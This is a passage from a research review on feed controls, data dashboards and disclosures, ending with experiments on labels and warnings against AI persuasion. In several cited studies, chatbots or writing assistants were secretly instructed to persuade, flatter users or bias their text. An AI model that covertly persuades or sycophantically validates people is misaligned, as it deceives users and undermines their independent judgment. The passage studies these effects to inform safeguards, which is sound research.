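- The menu group saw a list of popular news pages and the pages they already followed, and could follow or unfollow any of them with one click.
- A fourth group received the menu and the information about reliability.
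- A fifth group received the menu and similar information about political lean.

Information alone had no detectable effect on the pages people followed. In the group that received only the menu, 71% added or removed at least one page, although nobody had paid them or explicitly encouraged them to. In all three groups with the menu, the pages people followed became less partisan on average and closer to what they had said they wanted. Information about reliability did help the fourth group, who could act on it immediately and ended up following more reliable pages.

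The changes were still there four weeks later. Among participants who had also let the researchers track their browsing, following a page through the menu more than doubled the chance that they would visit it over the next month. Another group withdrew the researchers' access to their Facebook data before choosing pages and restored it only at the end. Their results were similar, so people were probably not choosing pages to impress the researchers.

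Following a page takes one decision that keeps having an effect, while reading a more balanced set of sites every week, as Balancer asked people to do, takes repeated effort. The Facebook result also raises the possibility that the sites Balancer suggested caused much of its effect. But it can't confirm this, because no group received information about political lean without the menu.

Suggestions worked less well in Social Mirror, where only seven of the 35 people who received them followed a suggested account. The Facebook menu was probably more appealing because it let people choose from a wide range of pages, whereas Social Mirror picked accounts from the other side to raise a score.

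Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, measured viewing on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, in a 10-day study with 15 people. Their software periodically summarised what users had been watching, prompted them to say what they wanted more or less of, and then changed the feed automatically. A comparison group could make the same changes but had to start the process themselves, which they rarely did.

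Videos that people said they wanted took up 58.7% of watch time with Compass and 21.0% in the comparison group. They also made up 49.3% of the videos in the feed with Compass and 20.3% without it. The comparison group therefore watched wanted videos roughly in proportion to how often they appeared. If Compass users had done the same, wanted videos would have taken up about 51% of their watch time. On this rough calculation, about four-fifths of the difference in viewing came from the altered feed and a fifth from people being choosier about what they watched.

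### Whose idea of a good diet?

Most people who worry about their phone use already want to reduce it, so they can judge a record of it against that goal. Fewer people have a target for the political mix of their news, so a display has to supply one or ask users to set one. The tightrope walker supplied one, much as a smiley face can for households comparing their energy use with their neighbours'.

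A norm supplied by a tool can only motivate people who accept it. Some people invited to try Social Mirror did not accept its norm. One replied, "All viewpoints are not equally worthy of respect and consideration," and others objected to reducing politics to left and right. People who chose to install a tool called Balancer presumably had fewer objections, so Balancer would probably affect the general public less.

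Asking users for their own target avoids this problem. In the Facebook experiment, people's stated preferences were less partisan than the pages they followed, so they moved towards balance without anyone telling them to. Results from Sachdeva and colleagues' trial of phone targets also favoured letting people choose their own, at least while rewards lasted.

The effect of adding a stated norm remains unclear. Social Mirror's score also implied that a more mixed network was better, and it had no detectable effect compared with leaving people alone. Balancer combined the norm with a weekly record and site suggestions. Researchers could isolate the norm's effect by showing some users Balancer's tightrope walker and others a plain bar chart of the same visits, without suggesting sites to either group.

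## Do feed explanations and controls let users change what the algorithm shows?

Compass worked mainly by changing the feed. People have to know that software chooses what they see before they can ask for a different feed, and in the mid-2010s many did not know this.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five of them (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left some of their friends' posts out of the News Feed. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. All but one of the 40 used Facebook at least once a day, so even daily use had not revealed the filtering to most of them.

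The researchers then showed participants their own feeds in a tool called FeedVis. One column listed everything their friends had posted over up to a week, and the other listed only the posts that Facebook had shown. Another view sorted friends by how many of their posts had appeared. Some participants discovered they had misjudged a friendship, because they had taken a friend's apparent silence as a sign of distance.

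Many participants were surprised or angry at first. But when the researchers let them correct the algorithm's choices, they moved only 17% of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden", though they moved 43% of their friends to a different category. By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 participants appreciated the filter, which mostly seemed to hide things like birthday greetings between other people.

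Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email, and 83% of them reported using Facebook differently. Thirteen had started using the feed settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed which posts they liked or whose pages they visited to steer the feed. Three used Facebook less, including one who had stopped altogether.

That would be an unusually lasting response to a single session, but the evidence for it is weak. The study had no comparison group and no logs. The researchers emailed participants to ask what they had changed "in light of what you learned in our study", and gave examples of possible answers. The paper also mentions nine people who reported no change, which would make the share 70% rather than 83%. Participants had spent one to three hours in the laboratory, far longer than most people would spend on an explanation inside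 an app.

Steering a feed through likes can also affect other people's feeds, because recommenders pool data across users. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of platforms with such recommenders and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw.

### Seeing the data can be reassuring

Google's My Activity page lists a person's past searches, videos and map use, and lets them delete entries or stop Google from collecting more. *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2021) asked 153 Americans to explore their own page for two minutes, then showed them up to nine of their past activities, some of them 18 months old. Google launched the page in 2016, but only 36% of the participants had visited it before the study.

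A third of participants said they were surprised by what they saw, yet 40% became less concerned about Google's data collection and only 15% became more concerned. Similarly, 29% thought they benefited from the data collection more often than before, while 10% thought they benefited less often.

About 37% of participants planned to change a setting, and 26% planned to use Google's products differently. Farke and colleagues did not check whether they followed through, and since people often don't do what they intend, fewer probably did. Participants who had become more concerned were much more likely to plan to use Google differently, but they were a small minority.

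The people who were most worried at the start were the most likely to become less worried. There was no comparison group, so some of that change may have occurred only because extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people are asked again. Farke and colleagues suggest that the page gives people a sense of control without any information about what could go wrong. It also shows only the raw record, not what Google has inferred from it. They conclude that such dashboards are good for the companies that offer them, but that the benefit to users' privacy is unclear.

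### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube users can press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on a recommended video, dislike a video, or delete it from their watch history. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested these options between December 2021 and June 2022 with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on videos. In four of those groups, the button sent YouTube a different one of these four signals, and in the fifth it did nothing. The sixth group had no added button.

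Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model classified the rest of the 163 million pairs. The effect of each signal is then:

share prevented = 1 − (bad recommendation rate with the signal ÷ rate with the dummy button)

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the results:

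- "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations.
- Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%.
- "Dislike" prevented 12%.
- "Not interested" prevented 11%.

People whose button sent "Not interested" still received 89 unwanted recommendations for every 100 received by people with the dummy button. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. Mozilla's standard was strict, since it required one click to stop every similar video, and someone who rejects one cooking video may still want others.

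Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for "Not interested". In August 2022 they ran simulated users that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the American political right, so that YouTube would recommend more of them. Each account then repeated a single action to get rid of the topic. Clicking "Not interested" on unwanted recommendations removed 88% of them from the homepage on average, more than any other method. But no method significantly reduced the unwanted recommendations beside a playing video.

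Differences in method may explain why the two results differ. The simulated users in the "Not interested" group clicked the button repeatedly and watched nothing in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, and they went on watching whatever they liked, possibly including similar videos. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside the video, where Liu and colleagues found that nothing worked. So clicking the button repeatedly can probably clear a topic from the homepage, but an occasional click does little.

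In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who knew about it, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of all respondents (0.56 × 0.828).

People in Mozilla's experiment had installed the extension themselves, and the button was in plain view, but only about a third of those who had the button (6,147 people) used it to reject a video. They rejected 30,314 videos, while the extension recorded 568 million recommendations. Most of those recommendations were presumably acceptable, but the figures suggest that making a control easy to reach does not make most people use it.

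Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants about their attempts to control their recommendations. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% reported no change, 23% reported mixed results and 27.6% said the unwanted videos stopped. One participant got rid of medical videos, but they flooded back a month later.

### Topic lists and custom feeds

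The buttons let people object to only one video or channel at a time. Since late 2025, platforms have introduced tools that let people describe what they want in words. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes one called Your Algorithm, which shows an AI-written summary of the topics that shape a person's recommendations. The user can ask for more or less of a topic, or add a new one.

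Instagram launched the tool in the United States in December 2025, only for its short videos. In April 2026 it extended the tool to the Explore page and made it available worldwide in English, and in June it added the main feed. Some recommended posts now carry a label, such as "From Running", that links to more posts on that topic or to the settings.

Your Algorithm shows part of the user model and lets people correct it, much like TalkTuner's panel for chatbots. The summary covers interests, but Instagram's description doesn't mention other things the company may have inferred, such as a person's income or mood.

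TikTok's Manage Topics has users choose from broad categories such as travel, according to Search Engine Land, whereas Instagram's list reflects each person's recent activity. YouTube is testing a custom feed in the United States. Users create it by typing a request such as "Help me unwind after work with guided meditations under 10 minutes." The feed appears beside the normal homepage and expires after 30 days without use. Social Media Today reports that a later update lets people keep up to eight feeds.

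In these descriptions, the companies don't report how many people use the tools or how much the tools change their feeds, and nobody seems to have tested this independently yet. Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' method by giving simulated accounts the same viewing history, asking for less of a topic on half of them, and counting how often that topic appears in each group over the following weeks.

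Low use is the more likely problem. A columnist at Social Media Today predicts that people will say they want such controls and then not use them. The column offers no usage data, but in the Compass study, people who had to start the process themselves rarely did. Instagram may share this concern. According to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026), its head, Adam Mosseri, has shown prototypes that open the tool when someone pulls down the feed or swipes up on a video.

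### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires both explanations and controls. Under Article 27, online platforms other than small ones must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them easily from the part of the interface where the ranked content appears.

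Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. A feed without it could, for example, show posts in chronological order or the most popular videos in a country. The Act does not require platforms to make this option the default.

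Few people will see an explanation in the terms and conditions while they are scrolling. In 2022 Mozilla urged YouTube to explain in the product itself what each button does, for instance that blocking a channel doesn't block similar ones. Article 27 does not explicitly require such in-product explanations.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many people choose a feed without profiling, and the Act does not explicitly require platforms to publish one. FeedVis provides only limited evidence, because although most of the 13 people who began using Facebook's settings chose to sort posts by date, they had just spent hours learning about the filter. Some participants who cut back on Facebook complained that the company kept moving the setting, and few people are likely to regularly use an option they have to keep finding again.

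### The sleep reminder that kept people watching

A recommender also responds to behaviour that nobody intended as an instruction. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a case in which this may have reversed the effect of a well-being campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users.

The platform had 28 celebrities record friendly videos, generally under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each of the campaign and comparison groups.

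The platform's recommender gives each candidate video a score based on the user's past behaviour, the video's features and the context, including the time of day. The videos with the highest scores go into the feed. For people in the campaign group, the platform changed the score of the reminder videos between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = usual score + *b*

Here *b* is a fixed bonus whose size the platform did not disclose. The bonus ended for each person once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so the campaign added at most one boosted video per person, while a typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. In the campaign group, 18.5% of people received a reminder, compared with 2.3% in the comparison group.

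During the campaign week, the campaign group spent 14.75% *more* time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the comparison group, and 2.18% more time overall. These figures measure the effect of the offer on the whole campaign group, including the large majority who never received a reminder. If the campaign affected only the roughly 16% who received a reminder because of it, their total use rose by about 13.5% and their late-night use by about 93%.

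Late-night use was still 3.6–6.9% higher over the eight weeks after the campaign. Total use was 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer detectable.

Chance does not plausibly explain the late-night result, although it is hard to believe that one short video could nearly double anyone's late-night use. Luo and colleagues' margins of error seem to treat each person's eight days as independent, which would make the margins too narrow. But the late-night effect is about 36 times its standard error, so it would survive a correction. The campaign also made no difference to people who never opened the app at night, who should not have been affected.

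### How the responses may have retrained the recommender

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". It works in five steps:

1. The recommender underestimates how much some people like videos of celebrities and related topics, so it rarely shows them any.
2. Because these people rarely see such videos, they produce little evidence that could correct the mistake.
3. The campaign puts a celebrity in their feed, and some of them respond with interest.
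4. The recommender uses this response to update its picture of their tastes, and shows them more related videos.
5. The feed now suits them better, so they watch more, even after the bonus has ended.

The content of the feed did change. Games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the campaign group, anime 2.2% larger and celebrity entertainment 1.5% larger, while news, cars and books made up smaller shares. In general, categories gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign. Most of these shifts continued over the following eight weeks.

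The results give little support to the alternative explanation that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity content. Advertising should have made people keener to watch celebrity-related videos in particular, but the share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out an advertising effect.

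The feed changed little in absolute terms, with celebrity entertainment rising from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommendations. Luo and colleagues expected the largest shift among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

Some of the change in the feed could also be a result of the extra late-night use rather than its cause, because the recommender takes the time of day into account and may show more games and anime to people who stay up later for any reason. Retraining is a plausible explanation for why the effect lasted, but the experiment randomised only the campaign and did not test the recommender's learning separately.

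### A promoted campaign and a private dashboard

The experiment doesn't imply that a weekly screen-time report would keep people up at night. Its reminder was a video by a popular entertainer that appeared in the feed, contained no information about viewers' own use, and gave the recommender new data when watched. A report in the phone's settings shows people their own use without entertaining them, and opening it doesn't give a video app data about which clips they enjoy. TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which allegedly cut teenagers' use by 1.4%, was also a notice rather than another video.

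The difference is smaller for displays that are part of the app. Your Algorithm passes people's answers directly to the recommender, and its labels lead to more posts on the same topic. Videos watched in YouTube's custom feed go into the normal watch history and may influence the main homepage. If Luo and colleagues are right about the cause, a more accurate picture of someone's interests can make an app harder to stop using. A person who asks for more running videos may get them and spend an extra half hour a day watching them.

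Whether that counts as a success depends on what the person wanted, so a trial of these controls would have to measure both what the feed shows and how long people spend on it. Judging by the sleep campaign, it would need to measure these for at least two months. It could also include a group whose feed doesn't use profiling, so that their responses couldn't retrain a personal profile. Such a feed may reduce use by itself. Luo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which use and engagement fell by roughly 20 to 50% when people either left Facebook or switched to a chronological feed.

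## Does a label or warning weaken an AI system's influence?

An influence disclosure is meant to change how people respond to a system without changing the system, whereas feed controls change what the system shows people.

In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described "persuasion knowledge", or what people know about who tries to persuade them, why, and with what tactics. When people recognise an attempt to persuade them, they draw on this knowledge, often to resist. For example, customers give less weight to a shop assistant's compliment once they remember that the assistant works on commission.

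If this is right, a disclosure should help only when it tells people something they didn't already know. A caption explaining that a car commercial is trying to sell a car, for example, should do little, because most viewers already know that.

Psychologists have tested warnings about human persuaders since the 1960s. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, cite an earlier review of 12 studies in which people warned before a message were less persuaded by it. The average correlation was 0.18 (a *d* of about 0.37). Wood and Quinn's own review also found that warned people resisted the message once it arrived. Before it arrived, however, warnings about topics that mattered little to people moved them *towards* the persuader's position, perhaps because people feel less gullible agreeing early than giving in later.

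Resisting persuasion seems to take mental effort. In three of the experiments Wood and Quinn reviewed, warnings made people much more resistant (*d* between 0.69 and 1.57). When the researchers distracted other participants between the warning and the message, the warning had no detectable effect. These experiments were small (the smallest had 20 people per group), so the effect sizes are imprecise.

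### An AI label and a statement of intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with 1,500 UK adults shows how much the content of a disclosure matters. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a bot that argued for it, and rated it again. The bot argued from facts and expert opinion, using the prompt that had persuaded people most in an earlier study.

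Two of the three groups saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner throughout. For one group, the card and banner only identified the bot as AI. For the other, the card also stated that the bot had instructions to change the reader's opinion, and quoted them. Average support for the proposal rose by:

- 12.6 points with no disclosure
- 13.1 points with the AI label
- 6.3 points with the label and the bot's intent and instructions

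After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). The interval is narrow enough to be good evidence that the label did very little. Adding the AI's intent and instructions to the label cut the shift in opinion by a further 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

The reduction appeared on all 60 issues, but this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about eight people per group discussed each issue and the statistical model pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average.

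About 79% of the people who saw the full disclosure could recall it at the end. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who recalled it because they had seen it. This estimate is the 6.66-point reduction across the whole group in this analysis divided by 0.777, the difference in recall between the two groups with cards. It assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who later forgot it, which is doubtful because a banner about it was on their screens throughout the chat.

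Participants seem to have used the disclosure much as Friestad and Wright would expect. Compared with the label-only group, they were more aware that the bot was trying to persuade them, rated it as more manipulative and reported arguing against it more in their heads. In the chats, 15.5% of them used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of the label-only group and 7.1% of the group with no disclosure. They were not significantly angrier, and they did not leave early. But the questions about arguing back came after the opinion ratings, so the experiment can't prove that arguing back caused the smaller shift.

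Several limits affect how far the result generalises:

- The disclosure combined the goal, the method and the order to conceal the goal. The experiment can't separate them, and the concealment may have been what put people off most. A company that gave its bot no such order would have a milder card to show.
- The researchers tested one model with one fact-based style of persuasion, and chose issues on which people had proved relatively easy to persuade.
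- Opinions were self-reported. Someone who has just read that a bot is out to change their mind may report a smaller change to avoid looking gullible.

People who saw the disclosure also considered the methods of the campaign behind the bot less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use such methods. A campaign therefore has little reason to disclose its instructions voluntarily.

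### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting data. It requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

In the experiment, it seems to have been obvious that the bot was an AI, since almost everyone recognised it as one even without the label. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one. A label could still be useful where people might mistake a bot for a human, for instance on the phone, and people may have a right to know what they are talking to even if knowing makes no difference to their opinions. But the experiment gives no reason to expect the rule to protect people from persuasion.

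Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding a duty to disclose intent, modelled on the EU's separate regulation on political advertising. That regulation requires political adverts to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria. It does not cover chatbots. A deployer could publish a harmless set of instructions and run another, so the duty would work only if someone could check the disclosures. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and auditable.

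### When the AI label is news

The label in the chatbot experiment may have failed because it told people something they already knew. That doesn't explain the result in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 1,601 Americans read a short message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They were told that the author was an expert AI model, told that it was a human policy expert, or told nothing about the author.

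Without a label, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written it. The label therefore changed many people's beliefs about who wrote the message, but it had no detectable effect on how much the message persuaded them. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), which rules out a reduction of more than about a fifth.

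One possible reason is that readers learn little about a message's motive from knowing who wrote it. A message in favour of paying athletes is plainly meant to persuade, whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues add that the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers may find credible from any source. The word "expert" in the label may also have reassured people, so a plain "AI-generated" label could have a slightly different effect.

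Some earlier studies found that people rated messages lower when they were attributed to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. In another, people liked vaccine messages less if they believed an AI had written them. But these are ratings of the message or its author, which are a poor guide to whether opinions change. In a third study in the survey, people considered an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

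### Warnings that the AI is on the other side

A warning can weaken an AI's arguments without mentioning any intent to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the consensus among economists and to stay truthful. Before the chat, participants saw one of four screens:

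- The first group saw no information.
- The second group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them.
- The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.
- The fourth group read a similar warning with details of the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the misconception, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 in the third group and 0.86 in the fourth. The partisan warnings given to those last two groups therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, and they worked significantly better than the general statement about bias. As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people given the strongest warning argued back more instead of withdrawing from the conversation.

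In this study, resistance to the chatbot helped people keep mistaken beliefs. Among participants who had strongly believed a misconception, 34.4% abandoned it completely after an ordinary chat, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. The researchers also told Republicans that the chatbot leaned left and told Democrats that the same chatbot leaned right. Each version used real facts, but the warnings evidently could work without giving a balanced picture. A smaller belief shift is therefore not always better, and a trial of warnings should ideally include both sound and misleading arguments, to test whether people become better at telling them apart or just harder to persuade.

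### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw no banner, and the rest saw one of three. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

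The plain AI label again had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18). But neither banner made people significantly less convinced that they had been in the right, or significantly more willing to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people see the AI and how much it influences them. The data support this reasonably well for willingness to make amends, where the estimated effects were close to zero (0.06 and −0.01). The gap is much less clear for people's belief that they were right. The two stronger banners reduced that belief by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, almost as much as the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. Only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant, but the two effects could easily be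 the same size. The confidence intervals for the belief in being right also include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment also had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much influence there was for a label to remove.

If the stronger banners did fail, one plausible reason is that they didn't take away what people enjoyed about the conversation. People felt just as understood and cared for with the banners as without them. They may also accept that a chatbot flatters other users but believe that it is right in their own case.

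### Suggestions that appear while people write

Autocomplete suggestions can shift people's views even though they don't seem to argue for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that secretly favoured one answer. When they paused briefly, it suggested a continuation of their text, which they could accept by pressing a key. Their posts moved towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

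Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". Persuasion knowledge is of little use to people who don't notice they are being persuaded, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing had a smaller effect, so the information in the suggestions can't be the whole explanation. Opinions shifted even among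 the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

The second experiment tested warnings. Weeks before it, the researchers had recorded the opinions of 1,097 people on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some participants read about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others read about it immediately afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

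The warnings were weak. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes a passage from the paper in which the researchers say they modelled them on the brief, general disclaimers in real products, such as the line under ChatGPT that it can make mistakes. The sample was also only just large enough to detect an effect the size of the one from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure, which was *d* = 0.25. If the 1,097 people were split evenly between no assistant, an assistant alone, and an assistant with each type of warning, a simple comparison of two groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24. Accounting for each person's earlier opinion would improve that chance, but the study could still have missed a modest benefit.

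The researchers don't know why writing with the assistant changes minds. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The suggestions may also bring one side's arguments to mind more easily. A general warning would do little about any of these. The older experiments on distraction suggest that warnings may also fail because composing an essay leaves little attention for arguing with the suggestions, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

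### Writers who accept the distortion

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to write paragraphs about political questions, then gave them an AI-written version to edit. Readers of the AI versions rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and the writers as 7.8 points more confident. Writers generally disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they edited the AI text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

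To find out whether writers just didn't know about the distortions, the researchers repeated the procedure with 669 new people. Some had to dismiss a pop-up before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing between the two versions. The pop-up listed distortions that earlier writers had disliked (for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme), distortions they had welcomed (such as clearer writing), or both, depending on the group. None of the pop-ups significantly changed how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it.

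Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers prefer AI text. That goes a little too far, because the pop-up described what AI *tends* to do, not what it had done to the paragraph on the screen. A writer could believe the warning and still think this paragraph was fine. A fairer test would show writers how readers had rated both their own text and the AI version. Many writers may still choose the AI version for its clarity, which would be a reasonable decision and wouldn't mean the warning had failed.

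### Search rankings, targeted adverts and sponsored answers

Warnings have partly worked against biased search rankings, a form of influence in which the system itself makes no argument. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Robert Epstein and colleagues had people research an election using search results ranked to favour one candidate, and measured how much the number of people preferring that candidate rose. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a replication of this research, gives an example from another topic, in which the number of people holding the favoured view rose 17.8%, from 135 before searching to 159 afterwards.

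In the 2017 experiments, the biased ranking shifted preferences by 39.0%. An alert about the bias reduced this to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert to 13.8%. People who saw alerts also spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only alternating the results between the two candidates eliminated the effect.

Microtargeting means tailoring a message to personal characteristics such as someone's personality. Fabio Carrella and colleagues tested warnings about it in political adverts and found that tailored adverts were still more persuasive than untailored ones (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025). This kind of warning reveals the method, but a political advert's aim is usually already obvious. The warning also doesn't tell people which of the advert's claims to doubt.

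A "sponsored" label beside a chatbot's product recommendation shows that someone paid for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research on sponsored Facebook posts to argue that such labels matter mainly when people hadn't already recognised the commercial purpose. Shoppers who assume a chatbot is neutral could therefore learn something from the label. But it wouldn't show whether the chatbot had instructions to exaggerate the product's strengths or leave out a cheaper rival. Without that information, shoppers may not know how sceptical to be of the recommendation.

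### Source, direction and form of influence

The experiments differ in what people learned, when they learned it and how the system influenced them:

| Message | What it revealed | When people saw it | Form of influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Source | Before and during | Arguments in a chat | No meaningful reduction |
| AI label with instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Source, intent and method | Before and during | Arguments in a chat | About half the shift |
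| AI label on a text (Gallegos and colleagues) | Source | With the text | Written argument | No detectable reduction |
| Partisan bias warning (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Alleged political lean | Before | Arguments in a chat | 23–28% less |
| Flattery banner (Ibrahim and colleagues) | General tendency | During | Validation | No significant reduction |
| Autocomplete warning (Dolan) | General risk of bias | Before or after | Suggested text | No significant reduction |
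| Distortion pop-up (Röttger and colleagues) | General tendencies | Before editing and choosing | AI-written draft | No significant change in choices |
| Search alert (Epstein and colleagues) | Bias in the ranking | During | Order of results | 43–65% less |

The evidence is strongest on AI labels. Three large experiments found no reduction in influence when participants learned that the source was an AI, and in one of them many participants had not already known this.

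Most of the warnings that worked told people which way the influence pointed, such as towards a named policy or against their own party. This gives people an idea of what to discount. Most of the warnings that failed described what AI systems in general may do. DiGiuseppe and Robison's randomised experiment offers some support for this explanation, since its partisan warnings worked better than its general one. But the partisan warnings also appealed to party loyalty, which may explain most of their effect.

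Warnings about general risks can sometimes help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found in three experiments set in a medical context that warning people about AI errors and biases made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Medical judgements often have a right answer, so people who become suspicious may have something to check the AI against, unlike people writing about the death penalty.

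It is unclear whether people resist arguments more easily than suggestions. Warnings failed against autocomplete and flattery, which fits this idea because neither gives people much to rebut. But search rankings don't present arguments either, and alerts weakened their effect considerably. One difference is that searchers had an obvious remedy in scrolling down. Autocomplete suggestions are just as easy to ignore, though, and people who accepted none still shifted. The comparison is also confounded because autocomplete users received vague warnings and searchers received specific ones. Giving chatbot and autocomplete users Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full card, on the same issues, would help separate the effect of the warning's specificity from any difference between arguments and suggestions.

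Timing can't explain why one of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's cards worked and the other didn't, because people saw both at the same points. Timing may still matter for autocomplete, where people read the warnings before or after writing but not while the suggestions were appearing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the biased suggestion, at the same time.

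## Do alerts and panels inside a chat help people resist manipulation?

Smith and colleagues tested alerts that appear in exactly that place, directly under the chatbot reply they concern. Their interface, DISARM, works in four steps:

1. The chat looks normal until the chatbot's third reply. A notice then appears in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Everyone has to go through it, along with a short tutorial.
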